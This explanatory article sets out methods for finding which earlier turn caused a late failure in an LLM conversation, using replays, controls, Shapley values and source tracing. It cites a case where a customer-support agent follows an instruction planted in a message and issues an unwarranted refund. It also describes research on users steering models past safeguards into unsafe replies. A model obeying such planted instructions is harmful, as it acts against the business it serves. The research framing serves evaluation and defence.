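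The adjustment at every token also weakened, even though the added network always had access to the instruction, so fading attention to a distant instruction can't explain that decline. The earlier conversation was a likely cause, because the requests from turns 2 to 10 scored 0.65 points higher on average when the researchers sent each one on its own.

The weakening was avoidable, however. The added network had originally learned only from single-turn examples, and its overall score, which also covers fluency and whether the reply answers the request, fell to 0.75 by turn 10. When the researchers put one to four unrelated turns before half of the training examples, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 in all ten turns.

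## Which earlier turn caused a late failure?

In another conversation, the online shop's assistant tells a customer in turn 6 that they have 14 days to return a coat. That is the limit for outlet coats, but this coat comes from the main shop, which allows 30 days. The error began in turn 2, when the customer mentioned a discount and the assistant wrongly replied that the coat must be from the outlet. Nobody noticed until returns came up. An evaluator who looked only at turn 6 might conclude that the assistant doesn't know the return periods, although it applied the outlet's rule correctly.

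Something similar happens when a model takes actions. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund is the visible failure, but the agent decided on it one step earlier.

Reading the transcript is an unreliable way to find the step that caused a failure. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs that Shah cites, the best language-model judges picked the right step about 14% of the time. The alternative is to change a suspected turn, rerun the conversation from there and see whether it still fails.

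### Replaying the conversation with one reply changed

Turn ablation tests one earlier turn at a time. To test one of the model's replies, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Save the failed conversation, including the exact input the model received at each turn.
2. Choose an earlier reply and replace it with neutral text, such as "Acknowledged."
3. Keep everything before that reply, and keep all of the user's recorded messages.
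4. Have the same model write the later replies again, up to and including the one that failed.
5. Repeat this many times, because the model may answer differently each time.
6. Do the same with the original reply left in place, and compare the two failure rates.

Suppose the shop runs ten replays of each version. Reply 4 explained how to wash the coat.

| Version | Failures in 10 replays | Change |
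|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 8 | – |
| Reply 2 neutralised | 3 | −5 |
| Reply 4 neutralised | 7 | −1 |

Reply 2 is the most likely cause. But the assistant still fails three times in ten without that reply, so there is sometimes another cause. The assistant may be guessing again that a discounted coat is from the outlet.

The unedited replays are essential because the recorded conversation failed, which makes any successful replay look like an improvement. Without them, neutralising reply 4 would seem to prevent three failures in ten, but two in ten replays succeed without any edit.

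Ten replays are also too few. If reply 2 made no difference, a gap at least as large as 8 against 3 would still appear about 7% of the time. The shop would need about 290 replays of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 80% to 70%.

Each edited version also needs its own control. After reply 2 is neutralised, the model rewrites replies 3 to 6, so the control should keep the original reply 2 and have the model rewrite the same four replies. In the control for reply 4, the model rewrites only replies 5 and 6. The table uses an assumed failure rate of eight in ten for both controls, but in practice a longer rewrite gives the model more chances to avoid the failure.

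Shah describes this problem for resampling, in which the model generates the chosen step again instead of receiving neutral text. Resampling an irrelevant early step also reruns the decisive step after it, so both appear to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which resampling still makes a statistically clear difference. In an artificial three-step process where the middle step decided the outcome, this rule correctly identified that step.

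The rule is riskier in long conversations. If 23 replies make no difference and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about one of them will seem to matter, and the rule favours the latest reply that seems to matter. Testing every reply also requires a lot of generation. In a 24-turn conversation, neutralising each of the 23 earlier replies once means generating 276 new replies, and the controls double that. Running everything ten times would take 5,520 replies.

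### When two replies are each enough to cause the failure

Now suppose that reply 4 also describes the coat as an outlet coat. The failure rates might then look like this:

| Reply 2 | Reply 4 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | 80% |
| neutralised | original | 80% |
| original | neutralised | 80% |
| neutralised | neutralised | 10% |

Neutralising either reply alone changes nothing, because the other still contains the mistake. An evaluator who tested one reply at a time would therefore conclude that neither caused the failure. Neutralising both together shows an effect of 70 points. However, a conversation with 23 earlier replies has 253 pairs to test, and if three replies repeated the mistake, neutralising any two would still leave it in the third.

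Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint effect among the replies that produced it. The evaluator starts with every earlier reply neutralised, restores the originals one by one and records how much each raises the failure rate. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value of a reply is its average over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the failure rate when only the replies in the set $S$ keep their original text, the value of reply $i$ among $n$ replies is

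$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl(v(S_i \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i)\bigr)$$

where $S_i$ contains the replies restored before $i$ in that order. In the example, restoring reply 2 first raises the failure rate from 10% to 80%, and reply 4 then adds nothing. In the opposite order, reply 4 gets all 70 points. Each reply therefore has a value of 35 points, and the two values add up to the whole effect.

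With 23 replies there are more than eight million sets to test, so Shah estimates the values from a random sample of orders, using each order both forwards and in reverse. Shah resamples the steps outside the set instead of making them neutral. In a test on an artificial process that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third. They summed to 0.909, against a true total of 0.91. Testing the steps one at a time assigned too much blame in total, because correcting either of the two faulty steps would usually have prevented the failure.

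Equal Shapley values don't show whether both replies need correcting, as in the shop's conversation, or whether correcting either step is enough, as in Shah's process. To decide what to repair, the evaluator also needs the failure rate for each combination.

Real conversations often contain the same information more than once. Park, Yoon and Lim (2026), in *TPBench*, used dialogues about matters such as hotel bookings in which the user changes a detail, for example the price limit. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for the current value after deleting different turns. As a control, they deleted irrelevant turns with the same speakers and of similar length and position. The table shows how often the model gave the right value in each of two collections of dialogues:

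| Deleted from the dialogue | SGD | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 80.1% |
| The turn with the change | 50.8% | 39.1% |
| One matched irrelevant turn | 67.2% | 80.1% |
| The turn with the change and every turn that states the new value | 7.0% | 1.9% |
| The same number of matched irrelevant turns | 64.8% | 81.1% |

A "turn" here is a single message. In SGD, deleting only the user's message that changed the value has an effect of 16 points, while deleting every statement of the new value has an effect of 58 points. The first deletion understates how much the user's change matters because the assistant had confirmed or repeated the new value in most dialogues, so the model could still find it after the user's message was gone.

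When all the evidence was missing, the model hardly ever indicated that it lacked the answer. In 45% of the SGD dialogues and 48% of the MultiWOZ ones, it gave the old value that the user had since replaced, compared with 9% and 6% when it had the full text. An outdated answer can therefore mean that the newer instruction never reached the model.

### What happens when all the replies are removed?

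Before looking for one harmful reply, an evaluator can check whether the model's replies did any harm. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* tested this with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3-14B, on the tasks that Laban and colleagues split over several messages. All five scored lower on the split tasks than when they received the whole task at once. In the recorded split conversations, the researchers then replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged." and had the model write the last reply again.

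Without the models' own replies, the average score rose by only .027, from .550 to .577 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval for the rise .013 to .041). The effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by .223 on tasks that require calls to software functions and fell by .133 on programming tasks, perhaps because a model revising a program needs its earlier draft. DeepSeek V3.2 scored .149 lower, while the other four models improved.

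On tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations (50.9%) into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successful ones (14.7%) into failures. The overall success rate therefore rose only from 69% to 75%. The 50.9% and 14.7% figures compare a new reply with the recorded one, so they include conversations whose result would have changed in a replay without any edit.

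Replacing long replies with one word also shortens the input. To test whether the shorter input explained the gains, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged." until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In 264 conversations, the short replacements raised scores by .069 and the long ones by .068. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −.04 to +.04, so length could still have an effect comparable to the .027 found in the full set. The lengths also match only approximately, because the researchers counted words and the models process tokens.

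For 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, the researchers added the missing control by having the model rewrite its last reply with the history unchanged. Scores were .358 higher with the short replacements than in these unedited replays, and .367 higher with the long ones. The gain is much larger than .027 because these were conversations in which the model had done worse than on the unsplit task. The replaced replies therefore lowered scores in these conversations, but the result doesn't show how often that happens in general.

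In Şenol's maths problems, removing the model's earlier replies also helped more often than it hurt. In 34 of 144 cases across three models, the model succeeded only without them, and in 5 only with them. Removing the replies raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 6% to 35%. With its replies in the input, it tended to keep asking for more information even after the user had provided everything.

Şenol also tested 100-turn conversations in which three models had to keep track of things such as a budget or stock in several warehouses. Accuracy was about 60% in the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20. When the software replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 65% and 71%. This repair is useful, but it doesn't identify the cause of the failures, because the summary shortened the input, removed the model's replies and supplied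 the right figures, any of which could have helped.

Results from everyday conversations are more mixed. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* used real chats about subjects such as coding, business and creative writing. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered the same user messages with different parts of the history, and GPT-5 judged the answers. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as or better than keeping the full text. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it a lot.

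The researchers classified 36.4% of later user messages as self-contained, which helps explain why so much of the history was unnecessary. But when a user complains that "the second one is not working", meaning a reference the model supplied, the model can't give a good answer without its earlier list. In the split maths problems, the user's messages contain everything the model needs.

In one of the real chats, an earlier reply caused a bug. The user had asked for code to plot data with UMAP, and later asked for code that uses another method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting that suited only UMAP. It wrote correct code when the earlier reply was removed. Claude Haiku 4.5, as judge, found errors of this general kind in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2.

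The researchers reran 96 of these cases, replacing all the earlier replies with random Wikipedia passages or computer code of the same length. The judge found none of the errors again. That result was nearly guaranteed, because the judge was looking for material carried over from earlier replies and the edited history no longer contained any. It is therefore weak evidence that the content of the replies, rather than their length, caused the errors. The researchers also didn't replay the unedited conversations, so we can't tell how many of the 96 errors would have disappeared anyway. A better test would score whether the new answers were correct.

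### Neutralising one reply at a time

Removing all the replies can't show which of them caused the failure, so *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* also edited replies one at a time, a method it calls Turn Surgery. The researchers selected 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse when the task was split than when it was given whole. They neutralised each earlier reply separately, let the model rewrite all the later ones, and obtained 1,440 usable results, or about six per conversation.

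At least one edit improved the final score in 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%). In 100 of those 151, several different edits each helped. On tasks with right or wrong answers, changing a single reply could turn 48.4% of the failed conversations into successes. In an average conversation, however, most edits (57.6%) made no difference, while 31.5% helped and 10.8% did harm.

The 63.7% probably overstates how often a single reply caused the failure. It comes from comparing the replays with the recorded result, and each conversation had about six chances to improve. If rewriting the later replies turned a failure into a success 10% of the time without any edit, six independent attempts would produce at least one success in 47% of conversations.

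The researchers ran unedited replays for 40 of the conversations, all with Qwen3-14B. Edited replays scored .085 higher on average than unedited ones (95% interval .027 to .154). Measured against the recorded results, the average gain over all 237 conversations had been .148. Of 219 edits, 57 scored higher than the matching unedited replay, 35 scored lower and 127 scored the same. So some replies were harmful, but many apparent rescues were probably luck.

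Distance from the end of a conversation doesn't help an evaluator find the harmful reply. An edit's effect had almost no correlation (−.005) with its distance from the final user message. Edits near the start helped slightly more, with a correlation of −.139 between relative position and effect, but this might only be because the model rewrites more replies after an early edit. Either way, software that drops the oldest turns has no particular tendency to drop the harmful ones.

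A single replay is also weak evidence about any particular reply. For each of 60 conversations, the researchers reran the edit with the largest effect twice. In 43 of the 60 (71.7%), all three runs agreed on whether the edit helped, hurt or changed nothing. The researchers had set the models to always choose the most probable next token, which should in theory give the same reply each time. Shah explains that models on shared servers still vary because small rounding differences depend on how the server groups requests. A model on the evaluator's own computer can give exactly the same reply each time if it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

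The researchers tested whether measurements of Qwen3-14B's attention and internal state could identify harmful replies with less compute than replays. The amount of attention to a reply didn't distinguish replies whose removal helped from those whose removal made no difference. Within the same conversation, helpful edits changed the model's internal state at later user messages slightly more than edits without effect. But no measurement worked across all the kinds of task they examined, so none can replace the replays.

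### Narrowing down the suspects

Replaying every reply takes a lot of computation, but tracing where the information in a wrong answer came from can narrow down which ones to replay. In an example from *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026), an airline's assistant promises that a customer's travel insurance will provide a full refund. A standard method that looks for the sources in a single pass picks out the previous message, which confirms that the booking has been cancelled but contains nothing about insurance. The promise was based on an earlier assessment, in which the assistant combined the customer's health reasons with an insurance entry in the booking record.

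Their method traces the claim backwards. It finds the messages that the claim draws on most, then the sources of each of those, and so on until it reaches something the user or the operator wrote. In one set of customer-service conversations, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87% on average. Other language models wrote the reference answers, and people checked some of them. The trace shows only where information came from. The deletion tests in *TPBench* show that a model can draw on a message and still give the same answer without it, so confirming that the message caused the failure requires a replay.

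Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, estimate which of the assistant's earlier interpretations was wrong, without replaying any of the conversation. Suppose the shop's assistant is trying to work out which coat a customer saw in the window. It has recorded from three yes-or-no answers that the coat is wool, isn't black and costs under €100. It suggests the only coat that fits, and the customer rejects it.

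Two other coats are possible. Coat B fits everything except the price, so one misunderstanding would explain the failure. Coat C is black and isn't wool, which would take two. If the assistant understands 90% of answers correctly and both coats were equally likely at the start, coat B is now nine times as likely as coat C. The record of the price therefore has a 90% chance of being wrong, and the other two records have a 10% chance each. In general, the probability that record $i$ is wrong is

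$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,\bigl(1-\ell_i(x)\bigr)$$

where $b(x)$ is the probability that the user wants $x$, and $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if record $i$ fits $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The three probabilities add up to 110%, because more than one record can be wrong at once.

The researchers tested this in a guessing game with yes-or-no questions. They inserted the misunderstandings themselves, so they knew where each one was. At the highest error rate, the top-ranked record really was wrong in 74.4% of failed games. The best simpler method, which assumes exactly one error, reached 62.8%.

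The assistant also uses the probabilities to decide how to repair its records, keeping a record that is probably right, asking the user about a doubtful one and deleting one that is almost certainly wrong. In games where Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own questions and made its own mistakes, recovery with this method took about 8 further exchanges on average, compared with 12 when the assistant always asked the user and 42 when it started again. Asking Llama to find its own mistakes worked less well than calculating the probabilities, possibly because whatever led it to misread an answer also affected its diagnosis.

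The calculation needs a complete list of what the user might want, which a shop with a catalogue has but a writing assistant doesn't. It also assumes that the user's wishes stay the same. If a customer changed their mind and rejected a coat, the assistant would become less confident in its interpretation of an earlier answer, even though that interpretation was correct.

Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, use replays to train a model to predict which user text contributed to an unsafe reply. They study conversations in which a user leads a model into such a reply. They replace a user message, or part of one, with neutral text, replay the conversation with the other user messages unchanged, and measure how far a score for unsafe behaviour falls. They count a fall of at least 0.40 as strong evidence that the text contributed, and one between 0.25 and 0.40 as weak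 evidence. They use text as a negative example if replacing it changes the score by less than 0.15. They discard a trial if an unedited replay doesn't reproduce the recorded conversation exactly.

Requiring an exact match removes random variation, but each edit then produces only one result. If the original reply was only slightly more likely than another, almost any change of wording could change it. The researchers therefore also tested the trained model's rankings by deleting the 15% of the user's words that it ranked highest, and comparing the result with random deletions of the same size. Deleting the highest-ranked words changed unsafe final replies into safe ones more often.

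Their unedited replays show again why a control matters. All 182 test conversations had originally become unsafe. In replays without any deletion, the judge that had helped build the data set rated 99 unsafe, and a different judge rated only 51 unsafe. An evaluator who deleted some text and counted every safe reply as a success would have credited the deletion with dozens of changes it didn't cause.

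The method can attribute a failure only to what the user wrote. That suits a study of users who try to get around safeguards, but in the shop example it would miss the assistant's mistake in turn 2.

### What a replay can't reproduce

A replay reuses the user's recorded messages, although a real user would have responded to the new replies. Suppose the shop's customer asked in turn 3, "Are you sure it's from the outlet?" If the evaluator neutralises reply 2, that question still mentions the outlet and may lead the assistant into the same mistake. The replay would then understate the harm from reply 2. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* therefore limits its conclusions to what happens when the user's messages stay the same.

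Edited transcripts can also be strange. When *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* filled the history with Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.2 in one case apologised for its earlier replies, calling them "unrelated garbage text". Deleting a reply leaves two user messages in a row, so many researchers insert a placeholder instead. But a series of one-word replies such as "Acknowledged." might make a model terse, so this placeholder isn't neutral in a test of style or persona.

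The evaluator could instead correct the suspected mistake and leave the rest of the reply alone. In the shop example, reply 2 would then say the coat comes from the main shop. This keeps the transcript natural, but it also gives the assistant the right answer, so an improvement could come from the new information rather than from removing the mistake. Running both versions helps separate these explanations. If the neutral reply works as well as the corrected one, removing the mistake was probably enough.

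Finally, some effects of a mistake are outside the transcript. If the assistant in turn 2 also marked the order as an outlet purchase in the shop's database, editing its reply won't remove that entry, so the assistant may look up the order in turn 6 and give the wrong return period again.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured what happens when the history and the facts disagree. They collected 319 cases in which an agent filling in a plan had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong meal for one day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from a saved copy of the task. The researchers scored how many of the next few entries that still needed filling in or correcting were right at the end:

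| History the new model received | Entries right |
|---|---|
| Unedited, with the mistake | 50% |
| Altered to show that the agent had entered the right value | 44% |
| Unedited, plus a note without useful content | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a note explaining the mistake and giving the right value | 66% |

The altered history and the explanatory note both contained the right value, but only the note helped. The altered history implied that the mistake had never happened, although the wrong entry was still in the plan. This false implication may not explain the whole gap, because the two versions also differ in other ways, such as where the right value appears and who seems to have written it. Still, the new models did worse with the altered history than with no edit at all.

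In a second experiment, an agent had just saved something in an app, and the researchers varied both whether the history reported success and whether the change was really in the database. When the change was missing, a report of success lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the change was there, the same report raised the share from 38% to 49%.

An evaluator who replays the shop's conversation therefore has to edit reply 2 and also reset the order database to its state before turn 2. Otherwise, the old entry may make the assistant fail again, and it will seem that reply 2 didn't cause the failure.
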